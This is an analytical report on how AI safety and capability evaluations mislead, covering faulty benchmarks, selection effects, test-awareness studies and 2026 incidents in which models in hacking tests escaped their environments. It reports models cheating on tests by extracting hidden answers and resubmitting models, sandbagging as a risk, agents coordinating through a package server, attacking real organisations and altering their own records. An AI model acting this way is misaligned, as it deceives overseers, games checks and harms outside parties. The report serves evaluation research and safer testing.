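| Tests accept incomplete solutions | Too high | False alarm | False assurance |

Tests that are too strict can keep a capability threshold from ever triggering safeguards. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved all 418 problems without a known fault and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. However capable a model was, it could reach 85% only by guessing or remembering what some of the faulty tests required.

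Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the sound problems, or 334 of them, and fails all the faulty ones. It scores 67% overall. If it has also memorized the answers to 66 problems it could not otherwise solve, its score rises to 80%, which matches its true success rate on sound problems. A developer who then eliminated the leaks but kept the faulty tests would lower the score back to 67% and make the benchmark worse at detecting a dangerous ability.

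Test design is only one reason a score may be too low. Developers usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it search files, run programs and try again. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. A developer who used the early scaffold could honestly report that GPT-4 had almost no ability to fix software.

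This matters for any claim that rests on a low score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a company that calls certain hacking challenges "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without the skills they require is unlikely to carry out attacks alone. The argument works only if a model that has those skills would pass. The post calls for better efforts to draw out models' abilities and for companies to explain what would change their minds.

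A false alarm often does less harm than a missed danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop biological weapons. Epoch still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions, since the tests made the danger plausible. But if a benchmark repeatedly exaggerates a danger, people may start to ignore its results, including correct ones.

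### METR's tasks and the limit of their range

A benchmark can also stop working because models become too good for it, even if every problem is fair and none has leaked. This happened to the best-known measure of how long AI models can work on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

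METR, where Kwa and colleagues did this work, has had to keep extending its tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the version released in early 2026, reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

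Suppose a model with a horizon of *h* hours has a chance of *h* / (*h* + *t*) of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours, so that it succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. On ten eight-hour tasks, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete about seven on average, and one with a 100-hour horizon about nine. The second model's horizon is five times as long, but the difference of two tasks could easily be luck. A suite needs enough tasks near a model's horizon to measure it well, and long tasks are expensive because METR has to find out how long they take people.

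A benchmark near its ceiling understates how much models are improving. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that permits a fixed amount of improvement before the developer must write a new one. If that improvement is measured on a benchmark at its ceiling, the score could stay flat while the model becomes far more capable, and the developer would keep relying on an outdated argument.

Tests of dangerous abilities can reach their ceilings too. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical Substack post, reports that a February 2026 Anthropic system card described the company's tests of AI research ability as saturated and gave a score of about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. When a model passes nearly all of such a test, the company can no longer use the test to show that the model is safe to release and needs other evidence.

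In November 2026, METR extended its range again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks cover work that the older ones missed, but people had to judge the proposed evaluations, which is hard to repeat for every new model version.

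*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a Substack post from the same month, argues that METR's measure overstates what models can do at work, because tasks that a program can grade tend to be clear-cut, while real work is messy. The post cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and reports that OpenAI's own measure of real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. This is compatible with the 16-hour limit, since METR's tasks could have been both too short to measure how well the best models do clear-cut work and too tidy to predict how well they do messy work.

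### Single questions and refusal rates

SWE-bench measures ability, while Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on evaluations "someone built".

Many of these evaluations date from a time when models mostly answered questions. They give a model one harmful request and count how often it refuses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) also notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A model that runs programs for hours can do harm without anyone asking it a harmful question.

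Even for ordinary conversations, a refusal rate can reward the wrong behaviour. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would score perfectly on refusals but fail to help people who need it. Anthropic recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Suppose a test has 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. If the test counts only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refuses all 100 beats one that refuses 47 of the harmful requests and answers 49 of the harmless ones. Counting both kinds of mistake gives the first model 50 errors and the second four. A simple total is still too crude where one harmful answer could do more damage than many needless refusals.

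Single-question tests also miss harm that develops over a conversation. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but together they suggest a romance scam. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate.

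This method can produce a much lower score from the same model. If a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, independently at each turn, it passes 98% of single-question tests but only about 82% of ten-turn conversations. Users who gradually escalate their requests could lower the ten-turn pass rate further. A team that switched methods would have to run both on the same model to tell whether safety had changed. The simulated user also has to be as persistent and inventive as real users, or the longer test will miss failures they would find.

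Anthropic had made part of this criticism in 2023, when *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* called many evaluation suites limited indicators of capability or safety. The company's February 2026 system card covered harmless requests, longer conversations and a more difficult set of single questions. The November post therefore recommends methods that Anthropic had already begun to use.

Leaked questions are also more dangerous in these tests than in SWE-bench. A model that has seen a harmful request in training may refuse it because it recognises the wording, then answer a new version of the same request. The leak makes the model look safer than it is, whereas on a test of dangerous ability it would cause a false alarm. Anthropic recommends using new and varied questions.

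AI graders can introduce the same error. Business Standard reports that a grader may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning. Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts. To find this error, the experts would have to read some of the answers the grader approved, not only those it rejected.

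## AI models that exploit or recognise their tests

Faulty tests and leaked answers made SWE-bench Verified less useful. A suite with neither problem can still overstate a model's safety if a developer uses it to choose among many candidates. The overstatement can grow if the developer also trains the model on the suite's results, or if the model finds a way round the tests or works out their purpose.

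### Choosing the highest score

Suppose each candidate model's test score is its true safety plus a random error, such as luck with the particular questions. Safety and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. A developer tests 100 candidates and releases the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of two, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Safety and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of any score, and the winner's expected true safety is about 1.8.

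| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

This can happen without bad intentions. The developer has chosen well, since a candidate picked at random would have a safety of zero on average. But quoting 3.5 as the winner's safety would be a mistake. On a test with new questions, the winner would score about 1.8 on average, because its earlier luck would not carry over.

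*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes this as the easiest version of the problem to correct, because developers can use Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. But developers seldom know how noisy their tests are, so retesting the top scorer on new questions is usually more practical. Neither method removes errors that would recur on the new questions, such as a grader's tendency to overrate polite wording.

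The result also depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same set-up and finds that such errors do little harm, since higher scores still tend to mean better candidates. But if extreme errors are common enough, this relationship can reverse among the top scores.

A rare grading bug can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in 100 triggers a bug that adds ten points to its score. The highest-scoring of ten candidates then has an average true safety of about 1.0, but the highest-scoring of 100 has only about 0.8. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one triggers the bug, and that candidate nearly always scores highest, however unsafe it is.

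### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control what happens. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The usual version is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

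In a safety pipeline, scores can improve through selection, training or exploitation. Selection picks the candidate with the best score without changing any of the candidates. Training changes the model to raise its score, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. In exploitation, the model finds a way to score well without doing what the testers intended. People can also change the measure, as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank did with their risk models.

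Training can do more damage than selection because it can produce behaviour that none of the original candidates had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a grader that learns to reward long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising against that grader produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate their graders, but later models might do so.

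### Three time horizons for one model

By June 2026, exploitation had become a practical problem for testers. METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

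METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about the model's honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
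| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It would have failed every time it cheated |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well in those attempts as in the others |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range | It would have succeeded every time it cheated |

For example, suppose the model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if METR counts cheating as failure, 70% if METR counts it as success, and 50% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. The task is therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

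If METR detected all the cheating, the model's honest success rate on this task is between 30% and 70%. Any cheating that METR missed counts as an honest success and inflates the result under every scoring rule. Discarding the cheating attempts could also make the estimate too high, because a model may cheat most when it is struggling, and the remaining attempts would then be unusually successful. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

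The choice of rule could decide whether a model passes a gate. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under the other two rules but not under METR's standard rule. The standard rule is reasonable for a customer who wants honest work, but it can hide a dangerous ability, as SWE-bench's overly strict tests can. It makes the least sense in a hacking test, where finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill.

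METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it had to rely on indirect evidence. It concluded, plausibly, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

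METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and the company had shared them. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate alone therefore does not show whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11% on a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 4.1% for the same model on tests by the security company Gray Swan. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 30% for the model on a third benchmark, which is still in development. The first two sources both report much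 higher rates, above 50%, for Grok and Gemini models. So these tests may be useful for comparing models, but none of the percentages measures how often a model will cheat on a company's own work.

### Models that behave better in a test

A test's results can also be misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. The usual worry is that models will behave better when they think someone is watching.

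Models have been fairly good at recognising tests since at least 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that year in which Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.83. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95, while human reviewers scored 0.996.

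The study measured whether models recognise tests, which need not change how they behave. The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. These mistakes could narrow the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, because a model that wrongly suspects a test might behave as well as it would in one.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report found that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and acted differently. Anthropic added that the models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. It also said a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

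In November 2026, peralice published a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to do so. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

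The model cheated almost five times as often without that line, so a developer who measured only the 7% would have underestimated its cheating in that condition. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one task, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling of several changes in earlier work. Selection could therefore explain part of the result, though a fall from 34% to 7% is large.

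### OpenAI's comparison of tests and real use

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the evaluation tested whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

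Hsu and Arnesen matched evaluation and production decisions by the choice the agent faced, looking for production decisions that tested "a comparable distinction". For example, an evaluation that warns an agent not to change a file would match well with a real session in which an agent read a similar warning, even if the rest of the job was different. Because the matching was approximate, agents could do better in production without ever noticing a test, for instance if real warnings are clearer than invented ones.

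All six models did worse in the evaluation than in production, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation attempts, depending on the model, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will think it should ignore the warning.

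These two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways. For instance, a clearly written warning could make it easier both to guess the purpose and to behave well. So Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that varied what the agents knew. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised success substantially, while telling it an incorrect one lowered success substantially.

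The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the objective affect behaviour in the evaluation. The imperfect matching could account for some of the gap with production, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong guesses caused all of it. The sample is also small, with six models from one company.

The test exaggerated the danger of these models, so the next time a model fails, a team could excuse the failure by saying that the model only misunderstood the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them. A correct ranking is not enough for a gate with a fixed limit, because a model that fails the test might be well within the limit in real use.

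A developer could raise the scores by making the test's purpose more obvious. But the test would then measure whether a model respects warnings when it is clear that this is being tested, which may be easier than respecting them in the middle of a real job.

A more realistic test is a better remedy, although it may not work for long. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes starting from real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model. Infobae reports that even then, inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal that the situation is not real.

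### What the model thinks will score well

The results for Fable 5.2 and for OpenAI's models may be compatible. The line peralice added to the prompt identified the test as a benchmark that measured behaviour. It therefore hinted at the objective, which made the difference in OpenAI's experiment. Perhaps models in a test do what they predict will score well. A model that predicts the grader will reward restraint would then behave better than usual, while one that predicts credit for finishing the task by any means would behave worse.

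An experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, also fits this explanation. They trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to hack and cheat on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help if the prompt said that it would be graded and it could see a grader.

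A realistic test with no sign of a grader would have missed that fault. Developers therefore can't rely only on tests that hide their purpose, because people also use models for work that is openly graded.

The explanation is still a hypothesis, which could be tested by telling Fable 5.2 that it is in a benchmark without saying what the benchmark measures. If the hypothesis is right, the model's cheating should fall much less than it did in peralice's experiment. If it falls just as much, Fable 5.2 may respond to being tested in a way that OpenAI's six models did not. Whatever the result, developers cannot correct a safety score by a fixed amount, because the score could be too high or too low.

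### Automated researchers and held-out tests

AI agents can now look for training methods that improve safety scores, and can try far more of them than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and power seeking.

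Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The main score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, where 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant a perfect result. A method that made 60% of the possible progress on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40% but have a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not ignore a difficult benchmark.

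This process could easily produce methods that suit the benchmarks and nothing else. The researchers used several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| Agents knew the benchmarks' names but could not see the test questions | Training on the answers |
| Agents had to improve several benchmarks at once | Fitting the quirks of one |
| Tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Making a model safer by making it less capable |
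| A held-out benchmark that the agents did not know existed | Fitting the benchmarks they could optimise |
| Petri, an audit in which simulated scenarios try to provoke bad behaviour | Luck in choosing a method by its held-out score |
| Trials on models up to 4.7 times as large | Methods that work only on the small model |

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that using several mattered.

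The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so a chosen method's score on it could be partly luck. They relied on Petri as the final test because they had not used it to choose anything. In Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, which is good evidence that much of the improvement was real.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one each time. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and they proposed only about four methods per failure, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. In the earlier selection example, the best of 150 candidates scores about 3.7 on average and the best of four about 1.5, even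 though all come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

An automated monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In the selection example, submitting the same model ten times and keeping the best result would add about 1.5 points on average without making the model safer. One such resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

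In a further experiment, closer to how a company might use automated researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best method reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising for Petri scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

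*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a more serious problem. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures that existing benchmarks can measure, but their method gives an agent nothing to optimise for failures that have no test.

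Held-out tests can also miss problems if a model recognises them as tests. In the Opus experiment, the researchers rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. But Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of this awareness are imperfect, so a method could have increased it without the researchers noticing.

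## AI test environments wrongly assumed to be sealed, 2026

During hacking tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations, and some of the models reasoned that the real systems were part of the test. The developers had relied on a fixed assumption that a model under test could not reach real systems, which was false from the start in some of the tests.

### An open connection at Anthropic

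Anthropic measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Anthropic switches off the filters that block such work for ordinary customers so that it can measure the most the model can do. The exercise is safe only if the model can't reach real targets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, concerns exercises supplied by Irregular, a start-up that builds security tests for AI companies. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

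Anthropic reported three incidents in July and a fourth in September.

| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of customer or business records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
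| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Kept saying that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The transcripts recorded the models' actions and reasoning, including the passages where Opus 4.7 recognised a real company. But the result of such an exercise shows only whether the model found the flag. Anthropic wrote a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

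A small random sample of runs would probably have missed the problem. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Testing the connection before each exercise would have been much more effective, because the fault was in the machines and probably affected every run that used them. A program could have done this in a few seconds by trying to reach an outside address.

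Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped its cyber evaluations the same day, and it had identified all three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, because another company's accident prompted the review.

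Anthropic first searched only the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, so it missed some in which Claude really could. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included the January incident, which had happened about seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious. The second search could still have missed something, but it relied much less on what people believed about each environment.

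One way to tell complacency from misconfiguration is to ask whether anyone had a way to check the assumption, used it and read the result. Anthropic had no process that reliably confirmed the machines were offline. The open connection was a misconfiguration, a mistake any two companies can make when each thinks the other has dealt with something. Leaving it unchecked for months was closer to complacency, even by a strict standard, because checking was easy and a mistake could harm strangers. The complacency was in how the company organised its testing, and nothing in its account suggests that a particular engineer ignored a warning.

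### Whether the models believed it was a simulation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly said its targets were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it said.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still thinks, very probably correctly, that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. But the open connection doesn't fully explain the attack, and Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

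The biased reasoning could mislead a monitor too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's reasoning that everything was simulated as correct. Like CrowdStrike's validator, they relied on the thing they were checking for their facts. A monitor that looked only at network traffic would not have had this weakness.

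Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated, which this time was correct, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The report about Anthropic that it published on 5 November dealt with a separate subject, how far AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

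### One supplier and several laboratories

Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI's model broke into a website that shared a name with the exercise's target. Meta said one of its models had breached a company. Irregular told The Record that these incidents were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

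When several laboratories rely on one supplier, their uneventful tests are not independent evidence that the tests are safe. Suppose each test environment has a 5% chance of being open by mistake. The chance that three laboratories' environments are all open is one in 8,000 if each laboratory sets up its own independently, but 5% if all three depend on the same setting.

A shared supplier also means that one repair can protect every customer, but the customers still need to know whether the fault affected their earlier tests. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, though this is not evidence that a Google model attacked anyone. Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any clients besides the three that came forward.

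In August, Irregular published a post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which said that internet access had been "unintentionally made available" and that Irregular had fixed the problem, but did not give the number of incidents. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular argued that the activity came from "a single evaluation scenario" and did not amount to materially separate incidents. If Irregular meant all of the cases, Anthropic's account contradicts this, because each of Anthropic's first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incident involving the shared company name, which was the only one it examined.

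Irregular attributed the shared name to human oversight, but also said that the real domain was not widely known and that someone can register a fictional domain after a test is written. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these explanations describe different failures. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking its environments would help if somebody had registered the domain later, but if the domain already existed, Irregular needed a better check at the start. If the environment had been sealed, the shared name would have done no harm in either case.

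### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on the developer platform Hugging Face had a different cause. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. Agents installed software through an internal server that fetched packages for them. OpenAI intended the server only for this, but agents found ways to leave one another messages on it and exploited its flaws to reach the internet.

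OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
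| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that somebody had gained an administrator's control of it | Took the server offline, closed the known holes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that intruders had broken in | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation, and connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

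OpenAI's staff were the first to see agents getting out, in May, but Hugging Face noticed the attack on itself before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alert two days later concerned an attack on its own network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. Investigators connected the two attacks after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company.

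METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs were outside their scope. They concentrated on the week of the attack, so the history of earlier warnings relies on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

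Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had checks that raised alarms, and people read them. On 27 June, responders correctly worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. Eight days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders dealing with the broken server did not know that the message board existed. Anyone who knew about both the broken server and the message board would have had a much stronger reason to keep the evaluations switched off.

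The agents' new capabilities explain part of the failure. They found flaws in the package server that its developer had not known about, and OpenAI had designed its controls for weaker models. This excuses what happened in May more than what happened in July. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that someone working through its research environment had taken over the server. It closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt the server, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. The repair was sufficient only if the agents could not find another hole, and they had just shown that they were good at finding them. This is clearer in hindsight, and the responders may have thought they were dealing with an ordinary security fault that a patch would fix. Still, the July failure was mostly one of judgement and communication, and less one of complacency.

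### Impossible tasks and altered records

OpenAI had also mishandled the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have used its existing results to find and remove the unsolved tasks, or watched the agents working on them more closely.

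Many agents already had the correct flag for their task but kept going because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. They took over real systems to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the program did not perform. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different records, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on a transcript to check whether a test stayed within its limits, because a log the agent cannot reach is much better evidence.

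### New rules for test environments

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models in July, and briefly paused its own. It admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since resumed both kinds of evaluation under rules that outside testers must also accept if they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

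| Rule | Mistake it addresses |
|---|---|
| Allow no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation | Believing that a connection is closed when it is open |
| Have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close supervision | Unknown flaws in the environment |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Agents searching elsewhere for a solution |
| Write "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access" | A false statement that makes real systems look simulated |
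| Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside its limits | Anything the other rules miss |

The fourth rule requires no extra work, and it still works if the configuration is wrong. If a model finds an open connection, the new wording instructs it to leave the connection alone, whereas the old wording is simply mistaken.

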